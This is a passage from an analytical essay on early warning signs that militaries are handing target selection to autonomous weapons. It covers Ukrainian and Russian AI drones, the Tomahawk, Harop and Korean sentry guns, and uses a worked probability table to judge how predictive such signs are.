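If the Chasiv Yar claim is true, a unit tried the last step, target selection, when hardly any Ukrainian drones had reached the second, lock-on. In 2024 Ukraine bought 10,000 drones with AI guidance, about 0.5% of the nearly two million it built. An observer who waited for lock-on to become common before worrying about target selection would have waited too long.

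Purchasing gave the clearest early sign, but it mostly pointed to the second step. In March 2025 Bondar estimated that the military wanted at least half of that year's drones to have AI guidance, Breaking Defense (2025) reported. The planned rise from 0.5% to 50% concerned AI that steers drones, not AI that chooses targets, so it did not forecast a loss of human approval. The rise may also have been smaller than planned. Nobody has published a reliable count, and McAuliffe cites reports that such drones remain a small percentage of the millions both sides have used.

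Ukraine's official wording gave no sign of a shift, because the country had no official definition of an autonomous weapon to change. CSIS found that training on the new systems took between 30 minutes and a day, while manual flying had taken many hours of practice. Shorter training could mean that less experienced people mark targets, but it is weak evidence of whether a person marks them at all.

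Jamming came before all of this and explains most of it. It is a cause rather than one of the six signs, and it doesn't predict much by itself because nearly every unit at the front faced jamming and most still used human pilots. Both armies also fly drones that unspool a long fibre-optic cable. Jamming doesn't affect signals sent through the cable, so the pilot keeps control until impact.

An earlier sign came from Russian research. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian investigation by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, found that a Moscow researcher, Dmitry Gavrilov, was discussing drone cameras and navigation without satellites in 2022. His name later appeared on patents for recognising military vehicles automatically. In 2023 a drone manufacturer told the Russian defence ministry about talks on a guidance system for small attack drones. The V2U appeared about two years later.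 But the investigation worked backwards from existing weapons, a method that makes any earlier sign look predictive. Many engineers discussed computer vision in 2022, and nobody has counted how many of them never contributed to a weapon.

### Weapons that went the other way

Human control has not eroded steadily. In the early 1980s the US Navy fielded an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk cruise missile, which a ship could fire at a Soviet vessel far beyond the horizon. The missile took half an hour to fly about 450 km at about 880 km/h, and a warship doing 30 knots could travel 28 km in that time. The missile therefore flew to an area, searched it and attacked what its sensors identified as the target. The Navy never fired it in combat and withdrew it in the 1990s, and for years no trend toward similar weapons followed.

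The reasons seem to have been mainly practical. The Soviet fleet was no longer the threat it had been, and a searching missile might find a merchant ship first. Neither reason obliges the Navy to avoid such missiles in future. The newer American LRASM anti-ship missile has some ability to select targets, though Boulanin and Verbruggen found few public details of how it works.

Israel's Harpy drone hunts radars by itself. Its successor, the Harop, has a camera and an infrared sensor, and an operator can watch the target and call off the attack until a few seconds before impact. In April 2016, Azerbaijan used the Harop against six Armenian targets, including a bus carrying volunteers, and reportedly kept an operator in the loop.

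The Harop still has an autonomous mode, apparently reserved for attacks on air defences. A sensor can detect a radar by its transmissions, but it can't easily tell who is inside a bus. The Harop seems to have been given an operator because it could attack more kinds of target than its predecessor. Human control over each attack increased, but so did the range of possible targets, which makes it hard to call the change a simple gain.

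The United States, Germany and Britain each started to develop similar loitering munitions that could find and attack targets alone, but cancelled them. Boulanin and Verbruggen attribute this to cost, technical trouble and controversy over letting software choose targets. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to own a weapon it could not control at all times. A development contract for such a weapon is therefore a weaker sign of a real shift than it would seem from the Harpy alone.

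The SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun completed in 2006, caused alarm for years because it was meant for the border with North Korea. Some accounts said it had a mode for firing by itself, which the manufacturer, Samsung, denied. Boulanin and Verbruggen also report that the gun could only alert a crew of at least two, who then decided whether to shoot. Accounts also disagree about where it was used. A 2010 Stars and Stripes headline placed armed robots in the demilitarised zone, but Boulanin and Verbruggen report that South Korea never fielded the gun there, because the 1953 armistice bars weapons from the zone. The army tried it in Iraq and Afghanistan and had retired it by 2017.

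A second Korean gun, the Super aEgis II, gives clearer evidence of a reversal. Its manufacturer, DODAAM, designed it to detect, warn and shoot without human help. Prospective buyers feared that it would shoot the wrong person and asked for safeguards, so the company added a setting that requires an operator to enter a password and then fire manually. DODAAM said that every user had chosen that setting, though the company is not a neutral source and a customer could change the setting later. As with the changes to Patriot after 2003, doubts about the machine's accuracy influenced the change more than any general principle did, and better recognition software would weaken those doubts.

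### How far one sign should move a forecast

Many signs weren't followed by a shift, so a sign's value as a warning depends on how much more often it appears in forces that later shift than in forces that don't. Nobody has measured the real numbers, so the ones here are illustrative. If 100 forces each have a 20% chance of a shift within five years, about 20 will shift and 80 won't.

| How often the sign appears | Among the 20 that shift | Among the 80 that don't | Chance of a shift once the sign is seen |
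|---|---|---|---|
| In 80% of shifts and 40% of non-shifts | 16 | 32 | 16/48 = 33% |
| In 60% of shifts and 10% of non-shifts | 12 | 8 | 12/20 = 60% |

The second sign came before fewer shifts than the first, but it deserves more weight because it rarely appears when no shift follows. A contract that pays for attacks no operator has confirmed may be a sign of this kind. A higher ratio of drones to operators is probably more like the first sign.

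The common sign is more useful when it's missing. Only 4 of the 20 forces that shift lack it, compared with 48 of the 80 that don't shift, so its absence cuts the chance of a shift from 20% to about 8%. This holds only if the state is open enough that an observer would have seen the sign had it been there.

If two signs have separate causes and neither makes the other more likely, together they are stronger evidence than either alone. Seeing both signs in the table raises the chance of a real shift to 75%. Signs that share a cause should not be counted separately. A wave of cheap drones might lead an army to buy more interceptors, give each operator more launchers, leave the automatic mode on and rewrite its manual, all within a year. If four such signs are each as weak as the first one in the table and always appear together, the chance is still 33%. Treating them as independent would give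 80%.

The evidence from the Zaporizhzhia strike is also easy to mistake for independent confirmation. The processor, the missing antenna and the stored code support each other technically, since the code rules out some innocent uses of the processor. But all three findings came from one set of investigations, and most of the articles repeat a single source, as with the Kargu-2 in Libya.

### The dated cases together

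In the table below, a sign is early if outsiders could see it before the shift, simultaneous if it became public at the same time as the new practice, and late if it became public only after the practice had begun. A sign is false if no shift was public by early December 2026. The table leaves out signs that are too recent to judge, such as the American targeting doctrine of April 2026 and the British slides. It also leaves out Minab and the use of Lavender, where people approved the targets. Eisenhower's delegation fits less well than the rest because it passed the decision to other people.

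| Case | Sign, and when outsiders could see it | Shift, and when | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic fire on US warships | Exemption in Directive 3000.09, 2012 | About 1980 | Late |
| Automatic fire on British warships | "Control" becomes "involvement", 2022 | By 2017 | Late |
| Eisenhower's delegation | 1956 policy paper, printed in 1990 | Mid-1950s to 1959 | Late |
| Perimeter | Blair's account, 1993 | 1985, if it was automatic | Late |
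| Anti-ship Tomahawk | Fielding, early 1980s | None, withdrawn in the 1990s | False |
| Harpy and Harop | Harpy's fielding, early 1990s | None documented, Harop added an operator | False |
| Cancelled loitering munitions | Development programmes, from the 1990s | None | False |
| Patriot | Official inquiries, 2004–2005 | Automatic fire in use by 2003 | Late |
| Four Predators per pilot | Test, 2005 | None | False |
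| Korean sentry guns | Completed in 2006 and 2010 | None documented | False |
| US Air Force flight plan | Forecast, 2009 | None so far | False |
| ATLAS | Army notice, 2019 | None | False |
| "Human" deleted before "operator" | Directive 3000.09, 2023 | None | False |
| Kargu-2 in Libya | UN report, 2021 | 2020, if it happened | Late |
| Processors in Russian drones | Lancet's processor, December 2023 | V2U, early 2025, as Ukraine describes it | Early |
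| Chasiv Yar | AI drone purchases, reported March 2025 | Mid-2024, if it happened | Late |
| Ukrainian drone groups | Press report, September 2025 | By then, if software also chose the targets | Simultaneous |
| Molniya without a radio | Recovered drone, by July 2026 | In use by then | Simultaneous |

Only one of the 18 cases, the Lancet, is early, and it is a weak case because operators often picked the weapon's targets themselves. The sample is too small to give rates. It includes only cases that somebody happened to notice, four of them come from a single war, and several marks depend on whether one disputed claim is true.
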